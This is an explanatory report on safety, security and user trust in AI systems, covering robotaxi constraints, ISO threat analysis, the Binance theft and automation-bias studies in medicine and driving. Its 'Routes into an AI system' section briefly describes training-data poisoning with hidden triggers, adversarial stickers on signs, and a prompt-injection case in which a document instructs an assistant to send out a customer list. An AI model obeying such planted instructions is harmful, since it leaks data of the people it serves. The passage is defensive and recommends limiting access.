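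All five fields are relevant to whether a car should enter a lane closed for roadworks. The safety engineer works out what could happen to the road crew, and the security specialist checks whether someone could move the cones on purpose. The machine-learning specialist checks the training data, since a model trained on too few examples of people in yellow clothing may not recognise a construction worker. Human factors include what the crew expects an approaching car to do. Negligence law concerns whether a reasonably careful driver would have entered the lane.

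Koopman illustrates the danger of a flawed specification with a rental scooter whose brakes threw riders off. Koopman did not remember the cause but guessed that the payment system might register a rider as not having paid and apply the brake without checking whether the scooter was moving.

### The cost of waiting

If automated cars already save lives, each month of delay to satisfy another constraint could mean more deaths. Waymo makes a version of this argument, citing a RAND Corporation study that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In the study's model, the earlier release prevented more harm.

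If engineers in the invented region above need two years to stop the increase in pedestrian deaths, waiting would spare 400 pedestrians but lead to the deaths of 1,400 other people. Supporters of the constraint should take those 1,400 deaths into account.

The best reply is that passengers choose to ride in the automated cars and receive most of the benefit, while the additional pedestrians who die did not choose the risk and gain nothing from other people's safer journeys. Many people accept a risk to themselves that they would think it unfair to impose on a stranger. This makes the constraint reasonable, but I doubt that it justifies an unlimited number of deaths among passengers, who also have families.

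The argument for early release also assumes that someone knows the cars are slightly safer than human drivers before release. Detecting a small advantage takes an enormous number of miles, and Waymo's 271 million are still too few to compare death rates. The argument is stronger for Waymo's city service, which has a long record and a large measured benefit, than for a newcomer with a promising simulation but much less driving evidence.

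A constraint need not delay everything, either. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways but still allows them on city streets, where the evidence of benefit is. Even this restriction may have a downside, because some passengers will now make the same freeway trips with human drivers. The ban's overall effect on injuries depends on how safe Waymo's cars would have been on those trips, which nobody can yet calculate from the company's published record.

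### Who sets the constraints?

Koopman and Widen's definition requires an assessor to identify everyone who might suffer a loss, but it includes no procedure for settling disagreements among these people. For example, a fire chief may want robotaxis kept out of busy districts where residents want the service. If every group could impose its own limit, perhaps no vehicle would meet all the limits. Even vehicles with human drivers might fail, because human drivers make all the mistakes on Koopman and Widen's list.

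Their own evidence from San Francisco shows how hard it can be to judge a claim of unfairness. Eleven of the fire department's 74 incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with one of the highest rates of emergency calls in the country. That concentration of risk looks unfair, but because of those calls, robotaxis would meet more fire engines there even if companies spread their cars evenly. A limit on incidents per district and a limit on incidents per emergency call could therefore give opposite verdicts.

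Constraints can also conflict in the car's software, so someone has to rank them as well as list them. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing. After a software update in 2025, some cars stopped for a bus but then drove on because the software classified them as blocking it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped took priority. Its safety board later looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on a recall.

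In California, elected legislators and state officials do part of this work. After complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, the legislature passed a law in 2024 that lets emergency crews order robotaxis out of an area and lets police report a car's traffic violations to its manufacturer. The DMV held a workshop and a public hearing before completing its own rules. This process gives people outside the companies a say, but it is slow. The DMV issued its first draft in August 2024 and completed the rules in April 2026. By contrast, Waymo's school-bus fault appeared with one software release, and the company corrected it across the fleet within about two months of the first known incident.

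Regulators working at that pace cannot write a separate rule for every new fault. California's rules therefore leave officials with a general power to act against an "unreasonable risk", and the officials must judge what is unreasonable each time they use it.

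## Security: when someone tries to cause the failure

Waymo's crash record comes from ordinary streets, where hardly anyone was trying to make its cars crash. Most safety evidence is collected under similar conditions. Engineers count how often parts fail and software makes errors, and they expect similar failures at similar rates in future. Security is protection against people who try to make a system fail or misbehave, and these people can change their methods after engineers have collected their data.

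### Why the arithmetic breaks down

Suppose a car has two sensors that look for obstacles, and each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both sensors miss the same obstacle is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Engineers use this multiplication to build dependable machines out of imperfect parts. Now suppose an attacker can reach both sensors, perhaps because both get their software from the same server. If the attacker blinds them on a fraction *a* of occasions, the chance that both miss becomes

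*a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.000001

With *a* at one in 100,000, the chance of failure is about 11 in a million, eleven times the original figure. A third sensor would cut the chance of a random failure to one in a billion. But if it used the same server, the total would still be about ten in a million, nearly all of it from the attacker, so a separate server would help more than another sensor.

Sensors can fail together without an attacker, as when fog blinds two cameras at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues on a 2024 seminar of engineers and researchers, lists the common causes of failure in systems with several machine-learning components as an open research problem. Weather records give an engineer some idea of how often there will be fog, but no such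 record exists for deliberate attacks, as Luca Arnaboldi, who researches cyber security at the University of Birmingham, points out in an interview with Green in *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?* An engineer cannot work out how likely somebody is to leave a rock in a car's path deliberately, but once somebody has done it, the hazard is certain.

An attacker can also choose when and where the failure happens. On the hypothetical foggy road, few misreadings led to an injury, because usually the road was empty or the driver was watching. Someone who alters the sign can choose a busy crossing and wait for a distracted driver, which makes an injury far more likely.

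Repetition helps the attacker too. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 will often get a perfect score on a benchmark like the one Kaur examined. But an attacker who sends it 3,000 such prompts has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, which may be all they need.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends surrounding unreliable AI components with several layers of simpler guards that check their behaviour. This is also good advice against attackers, provided they can't disable the component and its guards by the same route.

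### A threat analysis, step by step

ISO 21448 leaves attacks on vehicles to ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), a standard ISO wrote with the engineering society SAE International. The core of that standard is a threat analysis. A robotaxi company, for example, might analyse threats to a control centre that can order any of its cars to stop.

The analysts start with an asset, meaning something worth protecting, and the property they need to preserve. Here the asset is the stop command and the property is its integrity, since the cars should obey only genuine orders. The analysts then describe the damage an attacker could cause by destroying that property. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and 300 cars that stop together could block a city's streets. The analysts rate this damage from negligible to severe under four headings: safety, finance, operation and privacy.

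Next, the analysts trace the attack paths. An attacker might steal a remote operator's password, log in to the control centre and send the order from there. The analysts rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high. Under one method in the standard, an attack is less feasible the more time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires.

Damage and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company then decides how to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk by removing the remote stop, share it through insurance or a contract, or accept it and record why. It can also reduce the risk, for instance by requiring a second operator to confirm any order that would stop more than five cars.

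A hazard analysis of the same function under ISO 26262 would consider a car that stops in a fast lane because of a malfunction. The possible injury is the same, but the analysts ask different questions about what could cause it.

| | Hazard analysis (ISO 26262) | Threat analysis (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A malfunction | An asset that someone might attack |
| Harm | Physical injury | Injury, financial loss, disruption and loss of privacy |
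| Likelihood | How often the car is in a situation where the malfunction is dangerous | How much effort the attack takes |
| Role of people | Whether someone could regain control of the car | What the attacker knows and can do |
| Result | A grade from A to D for hazards that need special measures | A risk value from 1 to 5 |
| Needs revision when | The design or its use changes | The design or its use changes, or attackers find a new flaw or tool |

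ISO/SAE 21434 takes its scale for physical harm from ISO 26262, so the two standards rate the severity of injuries in the same way. Their measures of likelihood are harder to combine. A feasibility rating measures the effort an attack takes but not whether anyone wants to carry it out, so multiplying it by an accident rate would produce a meaningless number.

Feasibility ratings can also go out of date quickly. Green reports that contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own broke into a Tesla control unit in under 30 seconds in 2024, and that researchers there found 49 previously unknown flaws in automotive systems in three days in 2025. The 30 seconds doesn't include the time contestants spent preparing the attack. But if the method becomes public, other attackers don't have to repeat that preparation and need far less expertise, so an analyst who rated the attack as difficult has to rate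 it again.

Green also criticises ISO/SAE 21434 and similar frameworks for relying mostly on predefined failures of individual components, and notes that they predate generative AI. This is only partly fair, because an attack path in ISO/SAE 21434 can run through several components and a careless employee. The criticism is stronger when the path reaches a neural network, because nobody can list all the pictures that would make a sign reader output the wrong number, whereas an analyst can list the ways to log in to a control centre.

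### Routes into an AI system

AI systems have the weaknesses of ordinary software and some of their own. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) lists corrupted training data, misleading inputs and hidden instructions among the attacks on these systems.

An attacker who can change a model's training data can teach it a wrong response. The response may appear only when the input has some unusual feature, so the model behaves normally in every test without that feature. If the company takes its test examples from the same corrupted data, the wrong response may count as correct.

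An attacker can mislead an AI system through its inputs without access to its training. Green describes a speck of dust on a lens that makes a 30 mph sign register as 70, and someone could cause a similar misreading on purpose by putting stickers on the sign. The hazard to the car is the same, but the two cases need different tests because dust lands at random, while an attacker can search for an arrangement of stickers that works. Adding random dirt to 10,000 pictures measures the sign reader's average performance, but not how it performs on the worst picture an attacker could find.

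A third weakness is that language models receive both their instructions and the material they read as text. In the column *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, the South Korean lawyer Lee (2026) describes an assistant summarising a business partner's document. The document contains an instruction to send out the customer list, which the assistant treats as legitimate. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

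Lee thinks that telling the assistant to ignore outside instructions is not enough. The company should also limit what the assistant can read and where it can send data, and set separate permissions for looking up records and changing them, and for drafting messages and sending them. Then an assistant that follows an attacker's instructions can do little damage. The harm therefore depends on what access the company's managers gave the assistant. They may have connected it to an administrator's account for convenience, and a test of the model alone would not include that account.

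Attackers can also work through suppliers. The largest theft of 2026, for example, began with a tool that had been tampered with. Few companies build their own models, data collections and programming tools, so someone who tampers with a widely used product may reach many of its customers at once. Customers' own tests offer limited protection because they start from the product the attacker has already changed.

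### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report, which traces the attack back to June, when an engineer on the team responsible for the wallets holding Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

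In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. Someone posing as a project director at an invented company arranged several interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, and then sent a coding test containing malware. According to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026), the malware replaced a real development tool with a version that took commands from the attackers.

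On 20 October the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used one developer's computer and credentials stolen from the other to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets connected to the internet.

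Binance's emergency measures only partly worked. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters account of the incident report, says attackers were still removing money nearly four hours after the first transfer because suspending withdrawals did not block every route out. About $2.85 billion of the assets were later frozen or intercepted, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. North Korea denies the accusation.

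The two developers resemble the two sensors. They are very unlikely to both make a ruinous mistake in the same week by chance, but attackers who could reach both systems could cause both failures deliberately.

After the theft, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI is making hacking much easier, in an interview relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees about AI's role in the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the new thing was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. He describes the other steps as classic ones that needed no model: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

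Later in November, Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, suggested that the company may have given its internal AI tools too much access when it introduced them. InternetUA's *Binance пов'язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Yahoo Finance, adds that nobody has yet established the final technical cause.

Zhao's general claim may well be true, but the published account of this theft gives it little support, because no step in it clearly required the attackers to have their own model. Landymore's headline blames "vibe coding", or programming by telling an AI what to write. The first engineer was installing an AI coding tool when a malicious advertisement led to the tampered download, but an advertisement for almost any other programming tool could have done the same.

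Segal and He are easier to reconcile. Both point to permissions that were too broad, and an internal tool that can reach several engineers' machines is dangerous if an intruder controls it, whether or not it contains a language model. The published chronology doesn't include enough detail about what the AI tool did to show whether the attackers could have reached the two developers without it. If they could, the tool saved them some time; otherwise, the theft depended on it, and tighter permissions would have prevented a loss of billions of dollars.

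Segal also raises a problem that no software change would solve. To report a suspected fake job interview, an engineer has to admit to job hunting, possibly on a company laptop. Segal doesn't know whether this delayed anyone at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports. Binance has since run a simulated phishing attack on its staff. It gave the seven people who failed a serious warning and told them they could lose their jobs if they failed again. This threat may make people more careful about what they click, but it may also make them slower to report a mistake, and early reports are very valuable in an attack that unfolds over months.

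For the coding test, Segal advises running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. This works even if the engineer suspects nothing.

### When protection and safety conflict

Security measures usually make a system safer, but some of them increase the risk of an accident, and some safety measures help attackers.

Many machines go into a safe state when something goes wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a train, which stops when it fails. Anyone who can fake a failure can therefore stop the train. A car has a harder problem, because stopping in a fast lane is itself dangerous. Suppose the car brakes whenever either of its two sensors reports an obstacle. It will miss a real obstacle only if both sensors miss it, but an attacker can stop the car by fooling just one. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, the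 attacker has to fool both, but a miss by either one is enough to cause a collision.

| Rule for braking | Chance of missing a real obstacle | Sensors an attacker must fool to force a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports it | 1 in 1,000,000 | One |
| Both of two sensors report it | About 1 in 500 | Two |
| At least two of three sensors report it | About 3 in 1,000,000 | Two |

Requiring agreement between two sensors makes the car about 2,000 times more likely to miss an obstacle. Adding a third sensor removes most of this conflict between security and safety, as long as the sensors fail independently and the attacker has no single route to all of them. A security team that required agreement without talking to the safety team might never learn that it had increased the risk of a collision.

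Security needs frequent updates, while safety engineers traditionally want as few changes as possible. Troubitsyna and colleagues call this conflict the key challenge for the two disciplines. Each test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Waymo's trouble with school buses followed an update, and a hurried security patch could introduce a similar fault. Lin and colleagues warn that fixes can also open new security holes.

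How long a company should spend retesting a fix depends on the flaw. If a stranger could use it to disable the brakes of a whole fleet over the internet, a three-week delay is probably worse than the risk of a new fault. If an attacker would have to take the dashboard apart in each car, the company has time to repeat its tests. The choice is easier when the software that connects to the internet is well separated from the software that drives the car, because engineers can repair the first without invalidating most of the evidence about the second.

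A self-driving car that rejects commands from strangers will also reject them from a firefighter who needs to move it away from a burning building. California's 2024 law lets emergency crews order robotaxis out of an area, but an impostor might also try to use any channel that carries those orders. Strict identity checks would keep out more impostors, but they could delay a fire crew that needs a car moved immediately.

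Hospitals partly solve this problem for patient records by letting a doctor without the usual permission override the lock in an emergency, and recording who did so for later review. This deters misuse by staff, who can lose their jobs. It would be much weaker against an anonymous attacker abroad, so a robotaxi company might do better to limit what the emergency order can do. An order that moves one car to the kerb is far less useful to an attacker than one that stops the fleet.

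### One discipline or two?

Arnaboldi sees these connections as a reason to merge the disciplines, and calls it a mistake for safety and security teams not to talk to each other. A rock on the road has the same effect on the car whether it fell there or someone put it there. He also contributed to a formal proof that a system remains dependable only if engineers design for safety and security together.

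Lin and colleagues want to keep safety and security distinct, using safety for unintended harm and security for deliberate attacks. Their best argument is that the two need different tools. A sender can protect a message against noise on the line by attaching a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If noise alters the message, the number will almost certainly no longer match. An attacker who alters the message can calculate a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The two methods look alike and have the same purpose, but a specialist in checksums could easily fail to see why they are useless against an attacker.

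The distinction also helps describe systems that have only one of the two qualities. Lin and colleagues mention a car that is safe in normal conditions but open to remote hacking, and a medical system that keeps its data secure but gives biased results. A single grade for "safety and security" would hide which problem each has.

While an incident is under way, however, intent is a poor basis for choosing a response. A car whose camera is suddenly blocked has to slow down before anyone knows whether the cause was mud or paint thrown by an attacker, so it makes little sense for separate teams to design the responses to each.

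The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Lin and colleagues also want companies to consider safety and security together throughout a system's life. The most sensible arrangement is probably for specialists to share a list of losses and hazards and decide together on designs such as the braking rule, but keep their own methods for estimating failures and finding attacks. Accident figures have not settled the remaining disagreement. Arnaboldi's proof concerns a formal description of a system, and Lin and colleagues argue from definitions and examples. Better evidence would come from giving the same design to joint and separate teams and counting the serious problems each found. Arnaboldi, who told Green that "the real world doesn't care about your proofs", would presumably welcome that test.

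### UN Regulation 155 and current practice

The law already requires car makers to take security seriously in the many countries that apply UN Regulation 155. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the regulation in 2020, and Green notes that it has been mandatory for new vehicles in tens of markets since July 2024. A manufacturer needs two approvals from an official authority before it can sell a new type of car.

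UN Regulation 155 covers both a car manufacturer's cyber security management system and the vehicle itself. For the management system, the manufacturer must show that it can identify risks, manage those from its suppliers, watch for attacks on cars already on the road and respond within a reasonable time. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years, and the manufacturer must report on its monitoring at least once a year. For the vehicle, the manufacturer must assess the risks, put protections in place and test them. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates and requires the manufacturer to assess whether an update affects approved systems.

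Manufacturers often use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they comply with Regulation 155, though the regulation doesn't require them to use that standard. The United States is not part of the agreement behind the regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so no American authority approves robotaxis under Regulation 155.

Monitoring for the life of the car is the most useful of these duties, because a feasibility rating can quickly go out of date. The regulation is weaker on how security connects to safety. In the seminar that Troubitsyna and colleagues describe, participants including engineers from Waymo, Bosch and Nvidia agreed that neither Regulation 155 nor the two ISO standards give a clear method for including security risks in a safety assessment. Companies have therefore invented their own. Two manufacturers can hold the same certificate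 even if one reopens its safety case whenever its security team finds a serious flaw and the other has its safety and security teams work separately.

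## User trust: relying on a system neither too much nor too little

A partly automated car can become more dangerous even if nobody attacks it or changes its software, because after a year of good driving its driver may stop watching the road and fail to correct its next mistake. How closely drivers watch depends largely on how much they trust the car. Human factors researchers have measured trust in machines for decades, first among pilots and plant operators and now among drivers and doctors.

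### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when something could go wrong. Reliance is behaviour, such as looking away from the road or signing a diagnosis without checking it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how well it does its job. *Trust in Automation* (2004), an influential review by John Lee and Katrina See, explains how the three relate. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. For example, a nurse with 30 patients may follow a system she distrusts because she has no time to check it.

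People's statements about their trust also poorly predict what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study, a trainee general practitioner said of AI answers, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it". But three of the trainees recalled cases in which an AI answer had nearly swayed them.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust should also change when the system's abilities change. Lee and See use the term "poor resolution" for cases where a driver's trust barely drops when fog makes the system less capable. Trust can be specific to one function, as when a driver trusts the car to keep its lane but not to read signs.

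In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the errors of relying on a system too much or too little. Misuse, which in their sense involves no malice, is relying on it too much. Disuse is ignoring or switching off a system that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. They also described abuse, in which managers or designers automate a job without considering the effect on the people who do it.

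Automation bias is a common form of misuse, in which people accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In a commission error, a clinician acts on bad advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a doctor might overlook a growth in the bowel because the software did not highlight it.

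### How a better system can let more errors through

In the invented foggy road example, drivers relaxed enough to cancel out an improvement in the car's software. Users can also relax so much that more mistakes get through than before. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 5 of every 100 cases and its user catches 80% of them, so one gets through. The developer then reduces the mistakes to 2 per 100 cases, but the user has come to trust the system and catches only 40% of them, so an average of 1.2 get through.

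| | Mistakes per 100 cases | Share the user catches | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 5 | 80% | 1.0 |
| Improved system, if checking stayed the same | 2 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Improved system, with less checking | 2 | 40% | 1.2 |

If *e* is the number of mistakes and *c* the share the user catches, then *e* × (1 − *c*) get through. The improved system lets fewer mistakes through than the old one only if the user still catches more than half its mistakes.

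Users may check less because they so rarely find a mistake. With the old system they met one in about 20 cases, and with the new one they meet one in 50. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the result "calibration debt". Each satisfactory use raises people's reliance, while serious failures are too rare to lower it again. Kasneci and Kasneci offer this as a hypothesis and have no measurements of how fast the debt builds up.

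More suspicion can cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose the user of the improved system also wrongly overrules 3% of its 98 correct answers in every 100 cases. That adds almost three mistakes, more than twice as many as get through because of poor checking.

### Measuring reliance

An overall accuracy score doesn't distinguish misuse from disuse. To separate them, researchers ask people for their own answer, show them the system's answer and let them change their minds. They then take the cases where only one of the two answers was right and calculate two rates: how often people who were wrong switched to the correct advice, and how often people who were right kept their answer despite wrong advice. Ideally, both would be 100%. Pure automation bias would give a high first rate and a second rate near zero.

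Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates among 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an assistant built on a language model, and could keep or change their first answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

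| | Doctor wrong at first, CORA right | Doctor right at first, CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 171 | 48 |
| Doctor finished with the right answer | 110 (64.3%) | 31 (64.6%) |
| Doctor finished with the wrong answer | 61 | 17 |

The two rates are almost equal, but disuse led to more wrong answers than misuse because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong. Doctors kept 61 wrong answers that CORA could have corrected and gave up 17 right answers because of its mistakes. By these counts, a doctor who had copied CORA every time would have scored 87.5%, higher than the doctors scored using their own judgement.

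Automation bias can still do harm. A doctor who copied all of CORA's answers would have repeated all of its mistakes, and a score that counts all mistakes equally cannot show whether the doctors caught the dangerous ones. Chanda and colleagues therefore want researchers to report results separately for cases where the system is wrong. They cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, over 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure.

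Such cases are rare when a system is good. If it makes mistakes in 2% of cases, a researcher needs about 2,400 cases to see 48 mistakes. Most experimenters plant mistakes instead. Someone who sees a mistake in every second case has more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one in 50, so these experiments may underestimate misuse in ordinary work. But no patient suffers if a participant is careless, which could lead the experiments to overestimate misuse.

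### Doctors given faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

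Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from the second group missing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include this baseline. In that study, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the level reached without AI.

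The largest effect comes from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
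|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed similarly when the system's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested it only on those cases would not learn that its junior staff were much more vulnerable to incorrect suggestions. The system in the experiment was not a real product, and a real one that made 12 mistakes in 40 cases would probably not stay in use for long. The experiment is therefore better evidence that experience partly protects radiologists from being misled than of how often they are misled at work.

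### Drivers who learn to satisfy the car

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) calls this a paradox, because drivers must stay constantly attentive while having much less to do. They also usually remain legally accountable for a crash.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, studied how the behaviour of 14 people new to partial automation changed over a month of driving a Tesla with Autopilot. They drove more than 12,000 miles in total and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, as The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

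A quick nudge shows only that the driver has a hand on the wheel. Drivers had learned from using the safeguard how to satisfy it. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that if a car trains people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "then that's exactly what they'll do".

A second study, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, followed three groups of drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist. One group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system, and the researchers linked the technology to more distraction in all three. The first study, with 14 Tesla drivers, was far too small to reveal an effect on crashes. Still, transport specialists ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features above mechanical problems as road safety risks in a survey described in Reuters'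 *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026).

### Whether people lose their skills

Reliance can also affect how well people work when the system is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps during bowel examinations. The software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

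The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before doctors started using the software with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so the difference in sex cannot explain the fall.

Workload might explain why doctors found less. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors may find less with or without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per examination stayed about the same.

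*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors carried out 5,013 examinations before using AI, while using it and after they stopped. The study measured skill by the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
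|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results after they stopped using AI differed significantly from their results before they started. The study could have missed a modest decline in performance, especially because some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

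The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect wears off. If so, the Polish doctors had changed their habits rather than lost their ability, perhaps because they had got used to searching the screen less thoroughly. The Polish result is more relevant to a hospital planning for a software outage or a cyberattack, because an outage takes AI away from doctors who were using it the day before.

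Training with AI does not necessarily harm learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with computer-aided detection software later did better on their own, but the study included only six doctors.

### Teams and their stronger member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. If people and systems caught each other's mistakes, the two together should do better than either alone.

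The result depended on whether the human or the AI was better alone. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams outperformed the human by 0.46 when the human was better, and underperformed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who know more than the system can tell when it is wrong, while people who know less overrule it when it is right.

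Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. This shortfall persists, but the estimates are too uncertain to say that it has grown since 2024.

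AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. But medical trials have found similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. However, they did not clearly outperform the AI working alone.

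A developer therefore cannot assume that a human reviewer makes a system safer, and a safety case that relies on a reviewer needs a measurement of how often that reviewer catches the system's errors. The meta-analyses do not show that companies should remove the reviewer, because they mostly average performance over ordinary cases. A reviewer who slightly lowers average performance might still prevent a rare fatal mistake.

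### Explanations, confidence displays, pauses and training

Developers often hope that explanations will help users spot an AI system's mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

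Showing radiologists the AI's step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI, and by 7.2 points over showing them only its diagnosis. A list of five possible diagnoses brought no significant gain. When the first suggestion on the list was wrong, radiologists still followed it 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because five options look like a complete set.

Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step format works by helping doctors recognise errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this, but not among cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong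 in every format.

Citations can make users more likely to accept wrong advice. When physicians in the CORA study thought a source supported the system's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they also resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. The second comparison is based on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Citations can mislead because a passage about the right disease can look like proof even when it doesn't support the answer. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations failed to undo the harm from biased AI advice.

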